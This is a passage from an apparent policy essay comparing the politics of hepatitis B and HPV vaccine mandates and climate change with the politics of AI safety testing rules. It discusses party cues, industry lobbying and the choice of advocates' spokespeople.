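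The committee cannot be responsible for all of this, since newborn vaccination had already fallen by more than 10% in the two years before its decision. *Hepatitis B control in jeopardy*, a 2026 commentary, also objects to calling hepatitis B a "lifestyle disease," a label close to the association that health authorities had removed in the late 1980s.

Expert bodies kept the hepatitis B vaccine fairly uncontroversial for about three decades, much longer than Biden's AI order lasted. But this worked only while politicians left the experts alone. A board that is well protected from interest groups can still be controlled by whoever appoints its members, and the American AI testing center has had the same problem.

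### Climate change after 1988

In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." Democrats such as Senator Al Gore were also pressing for action. People who regret that AI risk work stayed quiet for years have a similar start in mind, with respected scientists, attentive newspapers and politicians from both parties.

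Oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests organized quickly. In 1989 they formed the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed compulsory cuts in emissions. The publicity about AI risk between 2014 and 2017 produced nothing similar. In both cases the warnings were about the future and few binding rules were in sight, but fossil fuel companies already had enormous profits to defend, and the obvious remedy was to burn less of what they sold. This suggests that an industry can organize before there is a bill if it can already see what one would cost.

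Voters took longer to divide. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) reports that in a 1989 Gallup poll, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried at least a fair amount about global warming. When Gallup repeated the question in 2001, the gap was 27 points, and it has grown since. Senators of both parties still agreed in 1997, when they voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

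Many accounts blame the partisan divide over climate change on industry-funded campaigns to cast doubt on the science. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on politicians, particularly Democrats. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that most voters can't assess climate science themselves, so they use party cues, or signals of where a party stands, as a shortcut. People can follow their own party's leaders or move away from the other party's. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans became more sceptical partly because they kept hearing Democrats call for action.

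Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into yearly measures of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures from 2001 to 2014. They used software to measure how often possible causes of scepticism, including cues from each party, appeared in the news. Changes in scepticism, including among Republican voters, went along with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. To test whether party cues affect scepticism, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They consider the results further evidence for their explanation.

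This is good evidence that politicians matter, but it doesn't rule out industry influence. Democrats talk most about climate change when they are promoting a bill or a treaty, which is also when companies have most reason to lobby and advertise. Companies can also work through politicians by funding their campaigns, and a study of news coverage would then attribute the effect to the politicians. The data are thinnest for the years when the party gap opened. The yearly series has only 15 points before 2001, and the gap was already wide by then.

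Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also found evidence that political leaders shape opinion. The study compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Experiments and comparisons over time and between countries also showed climate opinions responding to what political leaders said. Beliefs about evolution presumably come from family and church. Few people inherit a belief about testing AI models, so opinion on that subject will probably follow political leaders more, as opinion on climate change does.

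An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticizes mainstream environmentalism, argues that conservatives mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they already disliked, and that even conservative news outlets carried a more mixed message than the usual story of denial suggests. If so, climate campaigners could have influenced the outcome somewhat by working harder to keep Republicans among their spokespeople. But they couldn't have stopped Gore from becoming vice president, running for president and remaining the best-known voice on the subject.

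AI risk advocates would have had a similar problem if they had campaigned early. Elon Musk was the most famous person warning about AI between 2014 and 2017, when he was not a leader in either party. In 2024 he spent heavily to elect Donald Trump. If the public had come to see AI risk as Musk's issue in 2016, many Democrats might have liked it less by 2025, and advocates could not have planned for that.

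### How far AI resembles these cases

| | Hepatitis B vaccine | HPV vaccine | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised public attention | Hardly anyone, at the time of the school requirements | Merck, its opponents and the press | Scientists and politicians | Companies with popular products, then researchers and advocates |
| What industry stood to gain or lose | More sales | More sales, and a lead over a rival | Large losses from emission limits | Costs and delays from most safety rules |
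| Quiet expert route | State health boards | The same boards, which Merck bypassed | Expert advice, but large cuts needed political approval | Government testing, mostly voluntary |
| Speed | About a decade from the first vaccine to general use in children | Eight months from approval to the Texas order | A wide party gap within 13 years of Hansen's testimony | Eleven months from ChatGPT to Biden's order |

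The comparison with vaccines fails mainly because no vaccine maker has launched a mass-market product like ChatGPT. A vaccine normally reaches one child at a time through a doctor, and parents soon stop thinking about it, whereas people could try ChatGPT and form their own opinions. In Kahan's account, the hepatitis B vaccine stayed uncontroversial because most parents first heard about it from someone they trusted. After November 2022, AI risk advocates could not arrange a similar introduction to AI as a whole. AI also has no equivalent of the pediatrician, because few people know an AI expert and the experts disagree.

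Even after ChatGPT became well known, experts could for a while still pursue a dull safety measure such as Biden's reporting threshold without much publicity, but they had few official channels for doing so. State health boards had long had legal authority to decide which vaccines schools require, so Merck could have waited for them to act. No American agency had similar authority over AI models. Biden's officials therefore had to rely on an order that the next president could cancel, and advocates who wanted a lasting, binding rule had to ask a legislature. They might have sought a suitable agency before 2022, but it is hard to see why Congress would have created one for models that did not yet exist.

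We also can't learn much from the vaccine history about how an industry reacts to costly rules, because Merck wanted the mandate and the groups that opposed it were mostly religious and conservative. If the boards had been deciding whether to restrict Merck's sales, its lobbyists would have paid attention to them, and Culpepper's theory suggests the company would have done well there.

Climate change is a better guide to business opposition, because climate rules threatened established companies, which organized early. But unlike oil executives, several AI executives have warned about their own technology and backed slower development. Emission limits can also raise what ordinary voters pay for petrol and electricity, whereas a testing rule for frontier models directly affects a handful of companies. It may therefore be easier to keep Republican voters in favour of AI testing than it was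 to keep them in favour of climate policy. A long pause or an international treaty would impose costs on more people, which would make it closer to the climate case.

Climate change also depended on scientists for publicity in a way that AI did not. If Hansen and his colleagues had said nothing in 1988, no new product would have made the public curious about carbon dioxide, and attention would probably have come later. We therefore can't use climate change to judge whether silence would have kept AI out of politics, but it does show that early support from both parties offers little protection against partisanship over ten or fifteen years, even when the science is strong.

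Both histories suggest that advocates should care about who speaks for them. In the HPV experiment, disagreement nearly vanished when experts took the side people didn't expect from someone with their values. That result seems to support recruiting conservatives to warn about AI, but Kahan and colleagues advise against arranging such pairings because people who suspect manipulation are likely to trust the message less, and they cite Perry as an example. They preferred to encourage sincere advocates with a range of values on both sides of the debate. In the experiment, having such a range on each side reduced disagreement but did not remove it.

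AI politics in 2026 already has some of that variety, with Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both attacking the industry. Humans First is a riskier case because, even if its conservative leader is entirely sincere, an opponent could use the group's loan from the Center for AI Safety against it, much as Perry's critics used Merck's contributions against him. Senator Marsha Blackburn is harder to dismiss this way because she had her own reasons for opposing the moratorium on state AI laws.
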